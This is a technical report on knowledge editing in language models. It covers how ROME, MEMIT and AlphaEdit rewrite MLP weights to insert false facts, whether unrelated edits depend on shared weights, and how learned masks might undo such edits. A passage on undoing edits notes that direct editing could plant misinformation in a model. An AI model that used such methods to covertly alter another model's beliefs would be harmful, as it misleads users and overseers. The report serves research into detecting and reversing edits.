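# Whether knowledge edits in language models share a small set of critical parameters

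## What a knowledge edit changes and what it means for edits to share weights

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Researchers want such edits because some of what a model learns is wrong from the start or goes out of date, and retraining is expensive. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, discovered, radium). A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes the model give a new object for the same subject and relation. In an example from *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), the edited model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton". Radium is the original object, o, and krypton is the new object, o*.

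ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT, its successor for large batches, are the main examples of locate-then-edit methods, which choose a location in the network and use a formula to change the weights there. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model keeps them in large tables called matrices. An edit of this kind changes one matrix or a handful. The question is whether edits of quite different facts depend on the same small subset of those weights. "Sharing weights" can mean several things, and telling them apart requires some idea of how a model gets from the prompt to the answer.

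### From "Marie Curie discovered" to "radium"

The models at issue are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that appears in many editing experiments, the list has 1,600 entries. Suppose for simplicity that the prompt has three tokens: "Marie", "Curie" and "discovered". Their three vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector:

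vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Attention computes its output from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, so it is the part of a layer that can move information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of two matrices that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

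That final position is "discovered", a word that doesn't indicate radium by itself, so information about Curie has to travel there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked out where it travels using causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally and stored every internal vector, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually ruins the answer. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring one stored vector, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct object's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from MLPs (up to 6.6 points) and little from attention (1.6), whereas attention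 mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

In their explanation, MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that represents the subject at the position of "Curie" and add properties of that subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the property relevant to the prompt to the position of "discovered". Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site, early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also found it in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right, so the site is not specific to GPT-2.

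### The memory that ROME and MEMIT rewrite

Inside an MLP, the first matrix expands the incoming vector (to 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and the second shrinks the result back to the width of the residual stream. ROME treats the second matrix as a memory. The expanded vector acts as a key representing the subject, and the output acts as a value representing what the model associates with that subject. Multiplying the key by the matrix retrieves the value. The matrix in GPT-2 XL has about ten million weights, and each one helps retrieve a great many values, so this scheme doesn't give each fact its own separate weights.

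ROME changes one such matrix for one fact. It gets a key for Marie Curie by running the model on her name after various short random texts and averaging the expanded vectors at the last token of the name. It gets a value by searching, with gradient descent, for an output vector that makes the model answer "krypton" when placed at that token. The search penalizes vectors that also change how the model continues "Marie Curie is a". Finally, ROME uses a formula to alter the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value exactly and the pairs already in the matrix change as little as possible.

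MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers and inserts many facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to edit six consecutive layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, MEMIT finds the vector that the residual stream should hold after the last of the six layers. It then changes the lowest layer to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, the next layer to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up. It changes each matrix once for the whole batch, compromising between the new pairs and the old ones, so no new pair has to fit exactly.

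### How researchers test an edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues also built CounterFact, the dataset that most of this research uses. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert. The statements are deliberately false because editing would look easy if the model already gave the new object a fairly high probability. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and a set of prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects for which the original object is correct. Nearly all the objects are a single token (Park and Jo count 20,534 of 20,877 under LLaMA's tokenizer).

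Such a record gives three scores. Success (the papers call it efficacy) is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one. The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to the reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score, or specificity, is the share of neighbour prompts on which the original object is still more probable. After an edit that makes Pierre Curie a physician, the model should still say that Robert Millikan was a physicist. Crude methods fail on the neighbour prompts. For example, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J on the new statement reached 100% success, but the model then got almost 90% of neighbour prompts wrong.

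The table gives scores in per cent, with the unedited model's score in brackets. AlphaEdit is a later method that confines each change to directions that the keys of a sample of stored facts do not use. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments.

| Method and model | Edits | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
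| ROME, GPT-2 XL | one at a time | 100.0 (22.2) | 96.4 (24.7) | 75.4 (78.1) | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 in sequence | 50.2 (15.2) | 50.4 (17.7) | 50.2 (83.5) | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9 (15.2) | 88.6 (17.7) | 73.7 (83.5) | Meng and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama3-8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.3 (7.8) | 93.4 (10.6) | 69.0 (89.5) | Suresh and Hariharan |

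After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original only about half the time. MEMIT avoids that collapse but damages the model's predictions about neighbouring subjects. The main limitation of these scores for the question of shared weights is that they all compare the probabilities of two outputs. A success score of 100% is consistent with the model having lost radium altogether, or with radium remaining intact somewhere inside the network but ending up less probable than krypton in the output.

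### Why is one layer enough?

One reason to expect single-layer edits to fail is that later layers can partly compensate when an earlier one is disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual recall, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts and measured the change in the score (logit) of the model's preferred answer. The score usually fell by less than that layer had contributed. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. Earlier work had found similar backup behaviour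 in GPT-2 Small and attributed it to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly and found that for many of them the tracing effect peaks outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for instance at layers 16 to 20. ROME's edits still achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible rise in the new object's probability at every layer tested except the last. The location that tracing gave for a fact barely helped predict whether an edit would work. Once the statistical model included the choice of layer, tracing explained a further 0.1% of the variance.

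Facts seem to be retrievable by several routes, and when one route is damaged, others partly compensate. Yet changing one matrix almost anywhere in the model is enough to change the answer. Holmov and colleagues start from this puzzle.

Differences between disabling a layer and editing one explain part of the puzzle. Disabling a layer removes a contribution, while an edit adds a new and strong one, so evidence that later layers compensate for a missing signal does not show that they resist a false one. ROME also searches for its value vector with all the later layers running. If those layers would dampen a weak push towards krypton, the search settles on a stronger push. The experiments of McGrath and colleagues concern attention at the end of the prompt, not the MLPs at "Curie" that ROME rewrites, and they do not show that a second copy of the radium fact exists.

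More recent work does find something like resistance in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's contribution partly reversed that of the layer before (an average similarity of about −0.2, where −1 is exact opposition). When they strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction also grew. GPT-2 showed no such pattern. Later layers therefore probably counteract an edit in a Llama model in a way they don't in GPT-2 XL, so results from one may not hold for the other.

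It is still unclear what happens to the other routes. The edit may overwrite the only thing that mattered, or the old fact may still be retrievable while the new signal drowns it out. Holmov and colleagues argue for the second possibility. To explain how it happens, they claim that all ROME and MEMIT edits rely on the same subset of weights, whichever fact they change.

### Three things that edits could share

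An edit unrelated to the Curie edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The two edits might share the positions of the weights they depend on, the form of the change, or the route by which the new object reaches the output.

In the strict sense, edits share weights if they share positions, where a weight's position is its row and column in the matrix. ROME changes nearly every weight in the matrix it edits, at least slightly, so any two edits of the same layer change nearly all the same weights, and that overlap is uninformative. The more interesting claim is that edits depend on the same positions, so that setting the weights at one small set of positions to zero undoes both the Curie edit and the Space Needle edit. An edit could depend heavily on a weight it barely changed, if that weight was already helping to carry the signal. The main evidence for shared positions is that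 a single set of positions to zero, which Holmov and colleagues trained on thousands of edits, also reverses most edits of facts outside the training set.

Shared form is a weaker claim. It is true of ROME by construction, since the same formula produces every update, but it doesn't show that edits share positions. The keys for Marie Curie and the Space Needle could be large in different entries, in which case the largest changes would fall in different columns of the matrix even though both updates have the same algebraic form. Shared positions don't guarantee a shared form either, because fine-tuning and ROME can change the same weight in opposite directions and as part of quite different patterns.

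The route concerns what happens after the edited layer. Only attention in later layers can carry krypton from the position of "Curie" to the position of "discovered". Edits might all use the same few attention layers for this without sharing any edited weights. In the experiments of Hase and colleagues, for example, an edit of GPT-J at layer 5 and another at layer 17 change two separate matrices, but the new object could still reach the end of the prompt through the same later attention layers. Conversely, two edits could depend on the same weights in one matrix, while the attention that picks up a city for "is located in" differs from the attention that picks up an element for "discovered". Measurements of attention in edited models therefore bear on the route, and a claim about weights needs a separate argument.

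The distinction affects how someone could undo an edit. Meng and colleagues warned in the ROME paper that direct editing could plant misinformation in a model. If edits share critical positions, a defender could set the same positions to zero in any suspect matrix without knowing which fact someone had changed or what the original weights were. If edits share only a form, the defender has to search each matrix for a change of that form. If they share only a route, the defender has to intervene in the later attention layers, which leaves the altered weights in place.

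A related question is whether an edit replaces knowledge or hides it. When "radium" comes back after someone deletes a few weights and adds no information about Curie, the edit probably hid the answer rather than erasing it. Hiding would also help explain a common complaint about these methods, that facts related to the edited one tend not to change with it. For example, a model edited to give France a new capital still answers other questions as though the capital were Paris. But edits could hide knowledge without sharing weights. Each edit could rely on weights that no other edit needs, and a defender would then have to find those weights separately for each edit.

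## What the editing equations predict about overlap

ROME and MEMIT compute their updates with explicit formulas, so we can derive when two edits should overlap. Under these formulas, edits of unrelated facts can depend on the same weights but don't have to. Whether they do depends largely on how similar the keys and values of different facts are.

### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made the matrix W as good a memory as it can be, in the sense that the total squared error between the stored values and the values W retrieves is as small as possible. They then look for the edited matrix Ŵ that keeps this error as small as possible while meeting one extra condition, Ŵk* = v*. This is a textbook problem, least squares with an equality constraint, and its solution gives the update matrix:

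Δ = Ŵ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the original matrix, with 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns in GPT-2 XL.
- k* is the key for the subject, a column of 6,400 numbers.
- v* is the value that makes the model give the new object, a column of 1,600 numbers.
- v* − Wk* is the value change, the difference between the value the edit installs and the one W retrieves now.
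- C is a 6,400 by 6,400 table that records how large the entries of keys usually are and which entries tend to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit.
- The raised T turns a column into a row.

The denominator is a single number that sets the scale. Multiplying Δ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves v* − Wk*, the difference between the new value and the old matrix's output for k*.

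C⁻¹ protects the facts already in the matrix. If ordinary text often produces keys that are large in some direction, changing the matrix in that direction would disturb many stored values, so C⁻¹ shrinks that part of k*. This report calls C⁻¹k* the adjusted key.

Suppose someone makes the Curie and Space Needle edits separately, each in a fresh copy of the same model. W, C and the layer are the same for both, and both keys come from the last token of the subject. Only k* and v* differ. Any overlap beyond what the shared formula guarantees must come from similarity between the two keys or between the two value changes.

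### Where two updates are both large

The entry of Δ in row a and column b is a product of two numbers:

Δ(a,b) = Λ(a) × (C⁻¹k*)(b)

Each entry of Δ is the product of one number from the value change and one from the adjusted key. Every row of Δ is therefore a multiple of the adjusted key, which makes Δ a rank-one matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* to look for traces of an edit in the edited matrix. Roughly, an update is large at a position only if the value change is large in that row and the adjusted key is large in that column. Two edits overlap at a position only if this holds for both.

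Each row feeds one entry of the residual stream, which every later layer can read, and each column takes its input from one of this MLP's 6,400 hidden units. Edits that share rows therefore change what the MLP adds to the same entries of the residual stream. Edits that share columns have subjects that activate similar hidden units, after the adjustment by C⁻¹.

Chance overlap is small because two updates must share both rows and columns to overlap. Suppose the large entries of each update lie in a tenth of the rows and a tenth of the columns. If the rows and columns in one edit are unrelated to those in the other, both updates are large at only about 1,000 of the ten million weights in GPT-2 XL's matrix. The number rises to about 10,000 if the edits share all their prominent rows but their columns remain unrelated, and reaches about 100,000, or 1% of the matrix, only if they share the columns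 too.

### MEMIT merges a batch into one update per layer

MEMIT gives up exact fits because, with thousands of facts, they would probably conflict with one another or badly damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together, and for n facts the solution in one layer is

Δ = (r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₙkₙᵀ)(C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ)⁻¹

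Here kᵢ is the key of fact i in that layer, and rᵢ is the value change that the layer should supply for it. C₀ replaces C and is scaled by a weight that sets how strongly the method protects old pairs against new ones. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical weight. With a single fact, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by a factor slightly or far below 1, depending on that weight, so the argument about rows and columns still applies.

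Editing 1,000 facts in one batch still produces one update matrix per layer. Nobody can separate the part for Marie Curie from the part for the Space Needle and compare them, because the inverse contains every key in the batch, which makes each fact's contribution depend on all the others.

Holmov and colleagues trained their MEMIT mask on the last edited layer, using one batch of 1,000 facts, so all the training facts shared the same edited matrix. Reversing hundreds of edits in that matrix with a mask therefore doesn't show that hundreds of separate updates share positions. The relevant comparison is with their test batch, which has its own update matrix.

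Two MEMIT batch updates should resemble each other more than two single ROME edits do. Each batch update starts from a sum of 1,000 terms of the form rᵢkᵢᵀ. Whatever the terms have in common grows by a factor of 1,000, while independent variation between facts partly cancels and grows only by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. A tendency too weak to notice in one ROME edit could therefore dominate a MEMIT update. This makes a mask that transfers between batches weaker evidence about individual edits than one that transfers between separate ROME edits.

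Because MEMIT spreads one change per fact over the layers it edits, the value changes for that fact should point in roughly the same direction in every edited layer and fall in similar rows. The columns don't correspond across layers, since hidden units with the same index in different MLPs are unrelated. There is therefore no reason to expect a mask that works by deleting particular columns in one layer to work in another.

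### What a mask takes out of the output

A mask K keeps the weights where it has a one and sets the others to zero. Write ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, so that 1 − K has a one wherever the mask deletes a weight. For a key k, the mask removes this much from the output of the edited matrix:

(Ŵ⊙(1−K))k = (W⊙(1−K))k + (Δ⊙(1−K))k

The last term is part of the edit. The term with W is the contribution of the original weights at the deleted positions, and the same mask would remove the same amount from an unedited model given the same key. A mask can therefore change the answer by deleting what the edit added or by deleting part of the original weights' contribution. If the model returns to "radium" after masking, that alone doesn't show which deletion was responsible.

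For a ROME edit, the part that comes from Δ depends on the denominator (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, which is a sum with one term per column. In any row, the mask removes a fraction of the value change equal to the deleted columns' share of this sum. If the deleted columns in a row supply 80% of the sum for Marie Curie, the mask removes 80% of the value change in that row, whether the new object is krypton or anything else. A mask that deletes a random tenth of the weights removes about a tenth of the value change on average.

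Deleting a whole row removes the entire value change that any edit makes in that row, along with all of the row's original weights. A mask that deletes 10% of the weights can remove 160 of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 rows. A single mask could therefore undo edits of subjects whose keys have no large entries in common, provided the edits rely heavily on the same rows.

### A worked example

A matrix with two rows and three columns is enough to show both effects. The example uses C = I, the identity matrix, so the adjusted key equals the key. The numbers below are invented. Each key has a squared length of 5, so each update is the value change times the key, divided by 5.

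| Edit | Key | Value change | Row 1 of Δ | Row 2 of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 0.5) | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| Space Needle | (2, 0, 1) | (2.5, −1) | 1.0, 0, 0.5 | −0.4, 0, −0.2 |
| France | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0, 0.8, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 |

The Curie and Space Needle updates are both largest at row 1, column 1. Suppose the original weight there is 0.3, and a mask sets that position to zero after each edit. The Curie edit raises the weight to 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5. The key's first entry is 2, so the mask lowers the first output entry by 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, which exactly cancels the 3 that the edit added. The Space Needle edit raises the weight to 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, so the mask lowers the first output entry by 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, slightly more than the 2.5 that the edit added. In both cases, 0.6 of the drop comes from removing the original weight. Restoring the weight to 0.3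 instead of setting it to zero would leave a fifth of each change in place.

The one-position mask does not affect the France edit, because that edit's key has a zero in the first column. Its update is therefore zero there, and the deleted weight never contributed to its output. Deleting all of row 1 would also remove the France edit's change to the first output entry, along with whatever the original weights in that row contributed. The one-position mask leaves the change to the second output entry intact in all three edits, and whether the model still gives the new object depends on how much the later layers rely on that entry.

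The example favors the idea of shared positions because it puts the mask where the updates are largest. In the experiments, Holmov and colleagues found that updates at masked positions are on average much smaller than elsewhere in the matrix, so the original weights may account for more of the effect than they do in the example.

### How similar are the keys of different facts?

Several papers measure how similar two facts or their updates are, but they compare whole vectors or matrices. None measures overlap by position, for instance by counting the positions that are among the largest tenth of entries in both updates.

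The most extensive measurements concern keys. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, wanted to know why models break down after many successive edits. They derived how far an edit with key k₁ disturbs the value that the matrix retrieves for another key k₂. The disturbance equals the value change of the edit multiplied by

p(k₁, k₂) = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₂ / (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁

If p is zero, the edit does not change the other fact. The value of p was computed for many pairs of facts in models from six families, including GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3. In every layer of every model examined, the values clustered sharply around zero, with a minority of pairs far from it. The values were closer to zero in larger models.

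Most pairs of facts hardly interfere, but this isn't direct evidence against overlap, because positive and negative products can cancel. For example, the adjusted keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet they are equally large in both columns. The worked example shows the opposite mismatch. The Curie and France keys have a p of 0.4, so the Curie edit would noticeably disturb the France fact, but the mask that cancels the Curie edit does nothing to the France edit. Interference between two facts therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a shared mask would work on both.

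Keys do share some directions before the adjustment. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the few directions that account for a chosen share of their total squared length. They interpret these directions as features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. The C⁻¹ in ROME already shrinks directions that are common in ordinary text. But C comes from general Wikipedia text, whereas the keys of edits come from the ends of names. A feature that is common in names and rare elsewhere would largely survive the adjustment and could give unrelated edits some columns in common.

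The editing method SUIT removes the shared directions from the key before computing the update. Park and colleagues report that on Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, it preserves other knowledge much better than AlphaEdit, without losing editing success. Edits can evidently work without the part of the key that most subjects share, which counts against any claim that a successful edit must use it. The result doesn't rule out shared rows, and ROME, which keeps the shared part of the key, may still use it.

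### Value changes and whole updates

SUIT also restricts the value change. For each edit, it searches for two directions in the residual stream: w₁, which raises the score of the new object, and w₂, which supports the original one. It then swaps the residual stream's components along these directions, so the change is a multiple of w₁ − w₂. If ordinary edits work in a similar way, two edits share rows to the extent that their values of w₁ − w₂ are large in the same entries. The method doesn't require this overlap, because it runs the search separately for each edit.

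Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *NAMET*, come closest to comparing updates. They took the piece rᵢkᵢᵀ for each fact in a MEMIT batch and computed the cosine similarity between pieces, which equals the similarity of the value changes times the similarity of the keys. In LLaMA2-7B, their total score rose from 0.09 for 200 edits to 0.20 for 500 and 0.40 for 1,000, while editing accuracy fell from 98.5% to 86.8%. They conclude that facts collide more as the batch grows, but the total grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of edits, as a sum would if the typical pair stayed equally similar. Their comparison within the batch of 1,000 is more persuasive, because about 70% of the failed edits had similarity scores in the top half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, the pieces omit the inverse in MEMIT's formula, and that inverse affects which columns of the final update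 are large.

To protect stored facts, AlphaEdit multiplies every update in a layer by the same matrix, so all its updates to that layer lie in one subspace, a restricted set of directions. Updates can share a subspace without being concentrated in the same parameters. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) lie in the same plane but have no large entry in common. The subspace is also limited in size. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit stays stable for 3,000 successive edits but deteriorates after about 5,000.

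### Growing norms

Related studies track the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) through a long sequence of edits. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm rose throughout under all four editing methods tested on GPT-2 XL, while the norms of the other layers did not change. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that in Llama3-8B the norm grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to twice its original value with AlphaEdit, rising with every edit. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports abnormal norm growth in GPT-J over 10,000 MEMIT edits.

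The ROME formula explains part of this. With C = I, one edit changes the squared norm by (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖², where v_new and v_old are the new and old value vectors and k is the key, so the norm rises whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses the same case and finds that the squared norm grows exponentially over a sequence of edits. Edits seem to write stronger signals than the ones they replace, which fits Holmov and colleagues' view that edits work by amplification.

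Whether the edits write those signals at the same positions is a separate question. The sum of a thousand equal-sized updates would have about 32 times the norm of one update if they were all at right angles, and 1,000 times if they were identical, so in principle the norm's growth rate gives some information about how well the updates line up. In a real sequence, however, the updates differ in size because each edit starts from a matrix that earlier edits have already enlarged. Rapid growth could come from updates that line up or from updates that keep getting bigger, and we can't tell which from the norm alone.

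## How learned masks and neuron scores locate the weights behind a function

A learned binary mask, unlike the norm, has a separate entry for every weight, so it can in principle show which positions in a matrix matter. Researchers freeze a trained network, pick a task, and search for a mask of zeros and ones that preserves the network's ability to do the task, or one that removes it. They used such masks on small arithmetic networks and on the facts stored in GPT-2 before anyone tried them on knowledge edits. Those earlier experiments help show how much a shared mask proves.

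### Training a mask on frozen weights

A matrix with ten million weights has 2 to the power of ten million possible masks, so nobody can try them all. Gradient descent is the usual way to search a space that large, but it needs quantities that vary smoothly, and a mask entry is either zero or one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, got round this by training the probability of keeping each weight. Their procedure has six steps:

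1. Give each weight wᵢ an adjustable number lᵢ, its logit. The sigmoid function σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ) converts the logit into the probability of keeping the weight. All logits start at about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9.
2. Draw a soft value between zero and one, sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ), where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between zero and one and τ is a constant, here 1. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid.
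3. Round the soft value to get the mask entry bᵢ, which is 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The noise has the right shape to make bᵢ equal 1 with probability exactly σ(lᵢ).
4. Multiply each weight by its mask entry, run the network on the task and compute the loss. Add a penalty α × (l₁ + l₂ + …), which favours small masks.
5. Adjust the logits, and only the logits, to reduce the total. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient calculation ignores it and treats bᵢ as if it were sᵢ. This trick is the straight-through estimator.
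6. When training ends, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and set the rest to zero.

The rounding matters because a mask with fractional entries could rescale the weights, which might create a new function instead of isolating part of the original one.

The gradient that reaches a logit is

wᵢ × (slope of the loss in the masked weight) × sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/τ + α

The first part raises the logit if deleting the weight would hurt performance on the task, while the penalty α steadily lowers it, so a weight that doesn't affect the task moves towards deletion. Since the first part is proportional to wᵢ, it does little to protect very small weights. In an edited matrix, wᵢ is the original weight plus the update, so training depends on their sum and cannot isolate what the edit added.

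The penalty strength, α, can decide the result. If α is too low, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, so two tasks appear to share more than they do, while too high a value removes weights the task needs. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on everything the network could do, raised α until performance began to fall, and then lowered it until the network recovered to a level such as 95% of its original accuracy.

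Their masks pick out weights that are enough for a task. With a different loss, researchers can instead search for weights whose removal destroys an ability. Undoing edits uses this second kind of search, with a loss that rewards predicting the original object.

### What addition and multiplication share

Csordás and colleagues used two measures of overlap to compare the masks for two tasks. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same number by the size of the smaller mask. The two measures can differ a lot when one mask is much larger than the other. In one of their networks, multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every addition weight had also served multiplication, the IoU would have been only 26%, and the IoMin 100%.

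Nobody knows how much overlap to expect between the masks for two tasks, so the study relied more on inverted masks than on overlap. An inverted mask deletes exactly the weights the original mask kept. If the network then fails at the first task but still does the second, the tasks depend on different weights.

They tried this on two small problems. In the first, the network had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same input and output units for both operations and an extra input indicating which to perform. In the second, it had to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. The second problem should encourage sharing, since both halves require the same operation. The table gives percentage accuracy after deletion. Every network scored 100% before deletion, and guessing would score 1%. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reuses the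 same weights at each time step.

| Problem | Network | Deleted weights | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | those for addition | 13 | 69 |
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | those for multiplication | 20 | 17 |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | those for addition | 2 | 6 |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | those for multiplication | 1 | 2 |
| Two additions | Feedforward | those for a + b | 20 | 94 |
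| Two additions | Feedforward | those for c + d | 92 | 21 |
| Two additions | LSTM | those for a + b | 2 | 100 |
| Two additions | LSTM | those for c + d | 99 | 2 |

The networks learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights, but used many of the same weights for addition and multiplication. Weight sharing was more closely related to common inputs and outputs than to task similarity. In the add-or-multiply networks, sharing was also greatest in the layers next to the input and output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks have difficulty routing data from different places into a shared module because the weights that would do the routing also transform the data.

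To check that the method can detect sharing, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one addition over those of the other, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two pairs of numbers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers. The masks were also stable in a separate test on small image classifiers, where two masks trained for the same pair of image classes had an average IoU of 93%.

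Larger networks shared a smaller proportion of their weights, so the amount of sharing partly reflects how much spare capacity a network has. In the two-additions problem, when one addition's weights were deleted only from the hidden layers, accuracy stayed around 90% even on that addition. The hidden layers evidently contained several sets of weights that could each perform the addition, so the effect of a deletion depended on which other connections remained.

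### Why edits at one site should share weights anyway

Two ROME edits of the same layer share inputs and outputs, like addition and multiplication in the arithmetic networks and unlike the two additions. Based on those networks, we should expect the edits to share weights even when one changes a fact about a chemical element and the other changes a building's location.

A shared mask could therefore result from where ROME and MEMIT write, without any special mechanism for installing false facts. The model also uses the edited matrix to recall ordinary facts about Marie Curie. If certain weights are critical only because they are in that matrix, deleting them should also damage ordinary facts, whereas if they are critical specifically to edits, ordinary facts should mostly survive.

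The arithmetic networks are an imperfect analogy for ROME. They learned both operations through gradient descent on all their weights, and could separate the operations over several layers. ROME changes only one matrix, and its formula might produce more sharing than ordinary learning does, or less if the subjects' keys differ.

### Masks that remove facts from GPT-2

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) applied mask training to facts that GPT-2 had learned during pretraining. They looked for a small set of weights whose removal would make the model forget a chosen group of facts and nothing else. Each group had 11 to 40 facts from the databases WordNet and ConceptNet, such as "A house is a building". The mask covered the attention and MLP weights in the upper half of the model.

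Their loss has four parts. One pushes the model's predictions for the chosen facts towards a uniform distribution over all tokens. Two others keep its predictions for other facts and for Wikipedia text close to the original model's, and the last keeps the number of deleted weights small.

The table shows changes in perplexity for GPT-2 Small, averaged over seven groups of WordNet facts and three random seeds, with the original values in brackets. Perplexity goes up as the model gives the correct word a lower probability. A model choosing evenly among 100 words would have a perplexity of 100.

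| What was deleted | Share deleted | Chosen facts (162.4) | Other facts (73.2) | Text (37.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by learned mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Weights, at random | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons, by learned mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Neurons, at random | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks were selective. They also worked on 20 rewordings of the prompts that training had not included, and on GPT-2 XL. There, they raised the perplexity of the chosen facts by 536 on average and that of other facts by about 3. Neuron masks, which delete all the weights attached to a hidden unit at once, harmed other facts more than random deletion did, probably because one neuron takes part in many facts, while its individual weights are easier to separate. The weight masks did not delete any complete row or column, so they were not simply switching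 neurons off.

The overlap between learned masks doesn't support the conclusion that each group of facts has its own small set of weights. When Bayazit and colleagues trained three masks for the same facts from different random seeds, only about 3.7% of the weights in their union appeared in all three. For masks of different facts trained from the same seed, the figure was about 3.6%. Both are far above the roughly 0.005% that three masks of this size would share if they were scattered evenly, but part of the excess comes from the masks' tendency to concentrate in the same layers and attention heads. If overlap measured common storage, the figure for the same facts should be much higher than the figure for different facts.

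The contrast with the 93% for image classifiers probably comes from the difference between the two kinds of search. There may be few ways to keep a task running with as few weights as possible, but many ways to break it in a large network. So if separate masks trained for each of a thousand edits barely overlapped, this would be weak evidence that the edits depended on different weights. Testing one mask on other edits, as Holmov and colleagues did, is more informative.

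When Bayazit and colleagues left out the part of the loss that protects other facts, the mask shrank to 0.2% of the weights. The perplexity of the handful of facts it was trained on rose by about 21,000. The mask also disrupted a great many facts it did not target, whose perplexity rose by about 1,700, while the perplexity of ordinary text rose by only 0.2.

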